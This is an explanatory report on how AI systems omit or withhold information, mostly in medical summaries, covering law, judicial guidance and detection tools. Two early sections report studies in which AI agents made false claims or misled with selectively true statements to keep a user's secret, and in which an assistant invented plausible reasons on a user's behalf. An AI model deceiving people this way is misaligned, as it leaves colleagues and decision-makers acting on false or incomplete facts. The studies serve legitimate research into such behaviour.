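Some privacy research aims for messages in which nobody can tell that anything is missing. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an assistant to protect its user's secrets. For example, a user who needs time off for a job interview may not want the boss to know why. The assistant can leave out the reason, describe it vaguely, or replace it with a plausible invention. The study tested all three approaches with seven models in 792 situations, and a simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions each time.

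Replies that left the reason out kept 86.6% of the usefulness of unprotected replies, while replies that invented a reason kept 98.5%. Leaving the reason out also prompted questions. After the follow-up, the rate at which an observer could guess the exact secret rose by 8.3 percentage points when the assistant had left it out and by 3.9 points when it had invented something. However, on a measure that also gave half marks for guessing the right category, leaving the reason out still leaked less than inventing one in all seven models.

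"Usefulness" here means that the user got what they wanted and the recipient was satisfied. A lie about a dental appointment may well satisfy a boss, and it might do little harm. But if a medical summary replaced the ulcer with "occasional heartburn", the doctor would also be satisfied and might not learn of the ulcer until the patient bled. A decision-support system needs a measure of whether readers have the facts they need, because readers can be satisfied without them.

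The best choice may be to withhold a private item and say that something is missing. This reveals slightly more than a message that hides the omission, but it lets the reader decide whether to ask about it.

### Keeping a secret by giving another reason

Confidentiality instructions can also make agents mislead people. In *Trilemma* (2026), Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi simulated a company where AI agents divide two tasks among four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told a colleague in confidence that they want to avoid Bob because of repeated harassment. One of them has to take the task that involves working with him. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons, so an agent that wants to keep Alice away from Bob can't give its real reason without betraying a confidence.

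The researchers ran this with seven open-weight models and three levels of instruction about confidentiality. Each column gives shares of 140 agents:

| What the agent did | No instruction | Moderate instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | 71% | 29% | 1% |
| Revealed that its user was unprepared for the other task | 25% | 12% | 16% |
| Made a false claim | 21% | 29% | 28% |
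| Misled with true statements only | 38% | 47% | 41% |
| Did not deceive | 38% | 20% | 21% |

The moderate instruction cut disclosure by more than half, but the share of agents that deceived rose from 59% to 76%. A stronger instruction almost eliminated disclosure, but the share that deceived was no higher, at 69%. The extra deception therefore seems to come from having a secret at all rather than from how strictly the agent has to keep it.

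Much of the deception was by omission. An agent might cite Alice's real interest in learning something new as the reason she wanted the other task, and leave out the reason that mattered.

The row about preparation shows a different side effect. A team dividing up work would want to know that a volunteer isn't ready for the task, and the friend Alice told about this advised her to mention it. An instruction meant to protect private messages roughly halved the share of agents that mentioned it. Taraz and colleagues count this fact as confidential too, because Alice had not decided to share it. That is a reasonable reading of her wishes, but when an agent withheld the fact, her colleagues had to decide without it.

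Telling agents never to lie for Alice hardly helped. In a test with 100 agents, false claims rose from 28 to 30 and misleading true statements fell from 38 to 34. Under the moderate instruction, 28 agents that were trying to avoid Bob didn't deceive anyone, mostly because they declined to explain. This kept the secret while letting the others know that they hadn't been told something. But refusing to explain doesn't resolve anything, and only 16 of the 70 runs with that instruction ended with both tasks properly staffed.

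The experiment used a single scenario, designed so that no agent could get its user the preferred task while being honest and keeping the secret. Its percentages therefore don't measure how often agents mislead people at work. The experiment does show that the strong instruction would have looked almost completely successful if only disclosure had been measured.

### Data protection and AI law

European law has much more specific duties for exposure than for omission. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A personal data breach can involve lost or destroyed data as well as exposed data, but only if a breach of security caused it. A summary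 that leaves out a patient's ulcer doesn't qualify, because there was no breach of security and the ulcer is still in the record.

The GDPR's rules on data quality are more relevant to omissions. Organisations must keep personal data accurate, and people have a right to have incomplete data completed, taking into account what the data are for. One of the regulation's basic principles covers both omission and exposure by requiring data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The woman's summary is arguably inadequate for prescribing ibuprofen, and the message with her rent arrears includes more than the pharmacist needs.

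When an organisation completes someone's data at their request, it must normally tell everyone it has shared the data with. This is probably the closest the GDPR comes to a duty to report an omission. But it generally depends on the person noticing the gap first, which is unlikely if they have never seen the summary.

The EU AI Act has rules on data quality and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, asylum and medicine. Their training and testing data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. This could prevent some faults in risk scores, such as when a model predicts falls without data on patients' earlier falls. However, a language model trained on excellent data can still leave an ulcer out of a patient's summary.

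The Act's oversight rules require makers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits and remain aware of automation bias. This should make users more careful, but a doctor who knows about automation bias may still not know which fact is missing. The Act does not cover systems used solely for military purposes.

Under the Act, which the EU passed in 2024, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and asylum, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under that proposal, the requirements would not yet apply to either group.

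### Guidance for judges

Guidance for courts also tends to have firmer rules about exposure than about omission. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published new AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that they prohibit judges from putting court documents into tools the court doesn't control. Judges may use AI to summarise material if they verify the result. Using AI to spot inconsistencies in the evidence counts as high-risk and requires independent verification.

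A judge who checks each sentence of an AI summary against the evidence would catch an invented quotation, but not a witness whom the summary never mentions. The Canadian Judicial Council's approach to disclosure makes such an omission harder for anyone else to catch. According to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026), a judge's own use of AI will typically need no more disclosure than the help of a law clerk or a spelling checker, although courts must be open about which tools they use and how. The comparison suits spelling correction better than summaries, because someone who has lost a case and doesn't know that the judge used a summary can't ask whether it included her main witness.

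Quebec's courts come closer to addressing omission directly. *Juger est un acte exclusivement humain* (Vernier, 2026) describes guidelines that the province's four chief judges signed in August 2026. The guidelines distinguish "descriptive selection" (reporting who said what and in what order) from "normative selection" (deciding what is relevant or credible). Judges may use AI only for descriptive selection, and must check anything it generates against their notes, the recording or the source document.

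The distinction is hard to apply to a summary, although it identifies the right danger. Reducing six hours of testimony to two pages means leaving out most of what the witnesses said, so a person or a system has to decide which parts matter least. A tool that only described the testimony, without making that decision, would have to produce a summary nearly as long as the transcript.

A suspected hallucination, not an omission, helped prompt the Quebec guidelines. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, the newspaper La Presse had reported in March on a judge's decision that cited nonexistent cases. That created a sense of urgency among judges.

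### Is there a duty to report an omission?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains a general duty to report that a system has omitted information, and the press accounts of the Canadian guidelines mention no such duty. The AI Act does require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health that a system causes directly or indirectly. An omission that led to a fatal bleed could qualify, but only if someone linked the bleed to information missing from a summary.

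If a decision-maker overlooks someone's evidence, that person may be able to challenge the decision in court, according to the barristers' opinion on the asylum tool. But they can do so only after discovering the gap, so this remedy does little to reveal omissions.

A duty modelled on the rules for breaches would be difficult to apply to omissions. The 72-hour limit starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, and organisations are unaware of most omissions. There may also be too many to report one by one. At the rate of serious omissions that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes, a hospital that produced 1,000 notes a day would have to file 640 reports a day if it could find the omissions. A duty to measure and publish how often a tool leaves out important facts would be more practical.

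## How can omissions be found and reduced?

Finding omissions requires judging whether each fact in the source matters enough to the decision to belong in the output (salience) and whether the output includes it (coverage). If a summary leaves out both a bleeding ulcer and a childhood case of measles, only the ulcer counts as an omission. Salience is usually harder to judge, because nothing in a record marks a fact as important.

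### Learning from old summaries

OmitEHR, a program by Lin and colleagues, learns salience from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were common. It checks the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. It works as follows:

1. A language model compares the notes from 5,000 past admissions with the doctors' own summaries. It labels each of the 2.9 million sentences as absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it, or directly stated.
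2. A smaller model learns to predict which sentences the doctors' summaries reflect, using each sentence's wording, its position and the notes around it.
3. For a new admission, the smaller model scores every sentence in the notes.
4. The program removes duplicates and keeps the K highest-scoring sentences. Lin and colleagues set K at 100.
5. A language model checks whether the new machine-written summary covers each of the 100.
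6. The program flags the sentences that the summary doesn't cover, with the most salient first.

The researchers compared OmitEHR with a pipeline that asked a language model to rate the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed each program's top ten suggestions for 25 admissions:

| | OmitEHR | Full language-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
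| Suggestions that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Average per summary, at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Average per summary, both clinicians | 2.8 | 0.7 |

OmitEHR's advantage came from its lower-ranked suggestions, since the two programs' top suggestions were about equally good. It also cost less, at 3 to 13 cents per summary compared with roughly 16 to 87 cents for the other program, because its language model checked only 100 sentences however long the record was. When clinicians rejected a suggestion, they called it unimportant more than twice as often as they said the summary already covered it, which fits the view that salience is harder to judge than coverage.

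Clinicians don't fully agree on what a summary covers or on what it should cover. Two clinicians marked whether past doctors' summaries reflected each of 300 sentences, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.647, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The language model that produced OmitEHR's training labels did the same task and agreed less well with the two clinicians (0.45 and 0.41). The clinicians who reviewed the suggestions had a kappa of 0.43 on whether OmitEHR's suggestions were real omissions and 0.18 on whether the other pipeline's were.

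OmitEHR's main weakness is that it repeats past doctors' omissions. If a hospital's doctors rarely write that a patient lives alone, the model will rank such sentences low, even for a patient who can't safely go home to an empty house. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar fault, since it learned to predict the cases that clinicians had already recognised. Old summaries were also written to describe a particular stay, so one about pneumonia might reasonably leave out a past ulcer that would still rule out ibuprofen two years later.

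The study also measured how many of the program's suggestions were right, but not how many omissions the program missed. It probably missed many. Records averaged about 580 sentences, and the top 100 contained only 52% of those labeled salient. If the sentence about the ulcer ranked 101st, no one would check whether the summary covered it.

### Importance for a diagnosis

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), an older method, estimates salience without past summaries. It uses a language model to list the facts in a doctor-patient conversation, mark those missing from a summary, and suggest up to ten possible diagnoses. Each missing fact then receives a penalty of 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if important, and 0.1 otherwise.

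These weights could undervalue a lone clue to an unlikely disease, so the method also groups facts that point to the same underlying process. A fact in a group of n gets a second score of 1/n, and its penalty is the higher of the two scores:

total penalty = sum over missing facts of max(importance, 1/n)

If fever, chills and a headache all suggest an infection, each scores at least 1/3. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only clue to listeria, a foodborne infection, it scores 1, because a doctor who doesn't learn about the lettuce has no reason to consider listeria.

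Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts, and Schumacher and colleagues report broad agreement with the method. But a fact's importance for diagnosis can differ from its importance for treatment. The woman's ulcer does little to explain her knee pain, so MED-OMIT could give it a penalty of 0.1, the same as it gave one patient's trip to Vermont. A version for prescribing would need to measure each fact's effect on the choice of drug.

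### Thresholds with a guarantee

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) flags source sentences using a rule chosen to provide a statistical guarantee. A language model rates each sentence five times for importance and for coverage. The rule flags a sentence if its average importance is above one threshold and its average lack of coverage is above another.

CARE also flags possible hallucinations, using a method called conformal risk control. The hospital first collects n documents in which it already has labels for the hallucinated sentences. It counts the documents in which a given threshold would leave at least one hallucination unflagged, and picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

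(documents with a miss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk the hospital will accept. With 99 documents and an α of 15%, the threshold may fail on at most 14 of them. The chance that a new document contains an unflagged hallucination is then at most 15%, averaged over the possible sets of calibration documents. This holds for any summarising model, provided that the new document is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A stricter threshold must also never increase the number of misses.

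That method sets one threshold, but flagging omissions requires two. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added a coverage threshold without recalibrating, the average share of omissions left unflagged rose to between 19% and 50%, against a target of 15%. CARE therefore uses another method, Learn-Then-Test, for omissions. It goes through 441 pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with those that flag the most sentences. It tests statistically whether each pair could leave more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average, and stops at the first pair that fails. It then uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences.

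The hospital can then be 95% confident that, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions go unflagged, but it needs at least 19 labelled documents for this. If the true average were above 15%, the chance of seeing no misses in 19 documents would be less than 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%. With 18 documents, that limit would be 5.4%, too high for 95% confidence.

The guarantee assumes that new documents come from the same population as the labelled ones, so a hospital would have to recalibrate for a new department or a new kind of note. It also assumes that the labels are right. Bedi and colleagues used labels from GPT-5, which judged importance using one human-written summary per document as a guide. When two clinicians relabelled 15 of the consultations, the share of omissions left unflagged was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

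Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only an average. In the long documents, CARE left at least one omission unflagged 56% to 94% of the time. A missed ulcer also counts the same as a missed flu jab, and the researchers suggest weighting omissions by severity in future.

CARE caught about nine in ten omissions, but in long documents it flagged most of the source to do so:

| Source | Average length in sentences | Share of the source flagged | Share of omissions caught |
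|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Consultation transcripts | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Notes from hospital stays | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72.2% | 92.1% |
| Full records for discharge summaries | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% |

A doctor who has to read 236 flagged sentences out of 359 saves little time compared with reading the whole record. The guarantee doesn't make the flags precise. If the language model can't distinguish omitted sentences from the rest, CARE can meet its target only by flagging nearly everything.

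### Listing the facts before checking them

Language models find more omissions when they have a list of facts to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* had a model list the facts in a consultation and then check the note for each one. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt asking for the same steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

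Whether that false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how common omissions are. If 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the single prompt flags 37 of them and 56 complete notes, so 40% of its flags are right. If only ten notes have an omission, it flags about four of them and 61 complete notes, so only 6% of its flags are right, and doctors would probably soon stop opening them.

Another way to test coverage is to change the source. Suppose the record says that the woman's ulcer bled, and someone edits it to say that it healed without bleeding. If the summary mentions the bleeding, it should now look like a much less likely summary of the record. If it leaves the ulcer out, the edit should make little difference. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measure this with a language model's probabilities for the words of the summary:

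change = average log-probability given the original − average log-probability given the edited source

The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary covered a given fact and the other omitted it. Averaged over up to three edits per fact, the change separated the two kinds of summary with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. The best method that compared only the fact and the summary scored 0.64. When the researchers used edits meant for other facts, the score fell almost to chance, so the method responds to the specific fact being tested.

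Rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities, and the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.62 after the researchers subtracted that effect. The method also requires someone to choose which fact to test, so it addresses coverage but not salience.

### Planting a fact before deployment

A hospital can avoid the question of salience by testing software on a fact that it already knows to be decisive. Suppose testers take 100 records of patients with an arthritic knee and no history of stomach trouble. They plant a sentence about a bleeding ulcer caused by ibuprofen near the start, in the middle or near the end. As a control, they plant a harmless sentence about a broken wrist in the middle. The software summarises each version and then recommends a painkiller based on its own summary. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

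| Version of the 100 records | Summaries that mention the ulcer | Recommendations of ibuprofen tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0 | 80 |
| Ulcer near the start | 95 | 13 |
| Ulcer in the middle | 70 | 31 |
| Ulcer near the end | 93 | 15 |
| Broken wrist in the middle | 0 | 78 |

The software clearly has trouble with the middle of a record. The testers can also separate omission from underweighting in the 31 bad recommendations in the third row. If 24 came from the 30 summaries that omitted the ulcer, the software recommended ibuprofen to 80% of those patients, as if they had never had an ulcer. The other seven would have come from summaries that mentioned the ulcer, which means the software underweighted it. A longer summary might prevent the 24 bad recommendations caused by omission, but probably not the other seven.

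The broken wrist is a control that shows how much the advice changes for no good reason. Without it, testers could mistake these changes for a response to the planted fact. *Sense and Sensitivity* found that language models often changed their triage advice when someone rewrote a case in a way that left most physicians' advice the same. In those cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy at deciding who needed to see a clinician fell by 12.5 percentage points, while the physicians' accuracy changed by an average of 0.8 points.

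Mentioning the ulcer in all 100 records would not prove that the software is safe. Its true omission rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system that omits 3% of ulcers has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests also cover only the facts that testers thought to plant.

Testers can find omissions by changing a number that determines the correct recommendation and checking whether the software's recommendation changes. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms doubles the correct first dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Software that recommends the same dose for both weights has ignored the weight.

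Deleting a fact that is already in a record is harder than adding one, because records repeat information. Deleting the sentence about a patient's ulcer, for example, may leave behind a prescription for a stomach drug or a note to avoid ibuprofen. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes attempts to remove every trace of a fact from consultation notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the paper's checks. Most of the others failed because traces of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

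Deleting one fact at a time can also miss problems that arise from combinations. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, hid different combinations of eight facts from five small language models and measured how strongly each model favoured each diagnosis. Reviewers judged 11 of the resulting patterns medically invalid. In one, a statement that the patient had not travelled recently made a model favour an asthma attack. Hiding single facts revealed none of the 11, and hiding pairs revealed four. The researchers found all 11 by looking at groups of up to three, so larger groups might reveal others. Testing every group of up to three from eight facts takes 93 runs per case, compared with nine for single facts.

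### What the reader sees

Other remedies change how the software presents information. Links from a summary's sentences to their sources would help reveal omissions if they also ran from the sources to the summary. If the software showed the woman's record beside the summary and greyed out every passage the summary covered, the discharge letter about her ulcer would stand out. Hundreds of trivial sentences would stand out too, so the software would still need a way to rank the uncovered passages, as OmitEHR and CARE have.

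Explicit markers for missing data can help too, as they did on AbsenceBench, and a fixed list of questions lets software add them without first detecting a gap. Software that helps with prescribing painkillers could always include a line on stomach bleeding, and fill it in with one of four answers:

- The record reports a bleed, with the date.
- The record states that there has been no bleed.
- The software searched the whole record and found nothing about bleeding.
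- The software could not search part of the record.

A blank line in an ordinary summary could mean any of the last three. The list makes every summary longer, and readers may start to skip lines that nearly always have the same answer. A wrong answer could also do more harm than a blank, because a doctor who reads that a search found nothing has less reason to search again.

Software can also show evidence before its recommendation, or without one. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed displays for eight kinds of information for doctors treating sepsis in intensive care, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and recommended plans. They interviewed six care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using the designs on difficult cases. Some kinds of information helped the physicians resolve contradictions, for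 example, while others led them to consider alternatives. The physicians valued information that added to what they already knew, which supports showing the unusual facts first.

The study doesn't show whether the designs led to better treatment or fewer missed facts. Exploring evidence also took about 20 seconds more per decision in Benk and Miller's experiment, which would add about ten minutes a day for someone making 30 decisions. If the software selects the evidence, it can still leave out the fact that matters.

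### A second model and a longer answer

A second language model can review the first one's advice, as long as it also receives the original case. Wu and colleagues tested this on the NOHARM benchmark. In the December 2025 version, each reviewing model revised the previous model's advice to make it less harmful. The five best teams of three models scored 8.0 percentage points higher on safety than the five best single models. That comparison somewhat favours the teams, because the researchers tested many more teams than single models, so the best teams' scores were more likely to be inflated by luck.

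The 2026 version reports more mixed results. Wu and colleagues tested having a model review its own answer, having models review one another in turn, and having one model merge several independent answers. Teams did not always beat the best single model, and poorly arranged teams could do worse. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Review by another model scored an average of 2.6 points higher than self-review, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. These scores combine omissions with harmful recommendations, so they don't show how many omissions the reviewers found.

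Each reviewer adds cost and waiting time, and a weak one may add mostly noise. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small models evaluated the same medical answers. They agreed little on whether an answer advised self-care, a visit to a doctor or further tests, with an average kappa of 0.118. They also reported different numbers of omissions. The researchers recommend using several evaluators and publishing how far they agree. A hospital should also compare any reviewer's judgments with those of its own clinicians before relying on it.

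A simpler remedy is to ask the system for a complete answer. Wu and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for thorough advice in either 200 or 500 words. General-purpose models performed best with this prompt. Many of the clinical tools did better without it, probably because it interfered with detailed instructions their makers had already written. So a hospital can't assume that a prompt that improves one product will improve another.

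Longer answers also take longer to read. At 240 words a minute, a 500-word answer takes about two minutes and a 200-word answer takes 50 seconds. A doctor who reads only the first 200 words of the longer answer will miss anything added after that point.

### Flags that people ignore

Flagging an omission helps only if somebody acts on the flag. In a small trial of CARE, software that flags omissions, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of machine-written summaries, about half of them with flags. Without flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinicians and the software together identified 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

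However, the 79.0% counts every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician responded to it. With flags, the clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of omissions, which was more than without flags, but the difference could be due to chance. They highlighted only about half of the sentences CARE flagged as omissions, though some of the rest were probably false alarms. When a language model checked the edited summaries, the number of omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. The trial therefore shows that flags can show clinicians more omissions, but not that they improve the final summaries.

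Catching more cases usually means more false alarms. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying after a blood-forming stem cell transplant. When the researchers used the highest of five predictions for each patient, the models caught more than 90% of the patients who died, with a false alert rate of about 3 to 1. But all of the models missed one patient, whose predicted risk never rose above 18%. The patient's decline didn't show clearly in the laboratory results, so another model using the same results would probably have missed it too.
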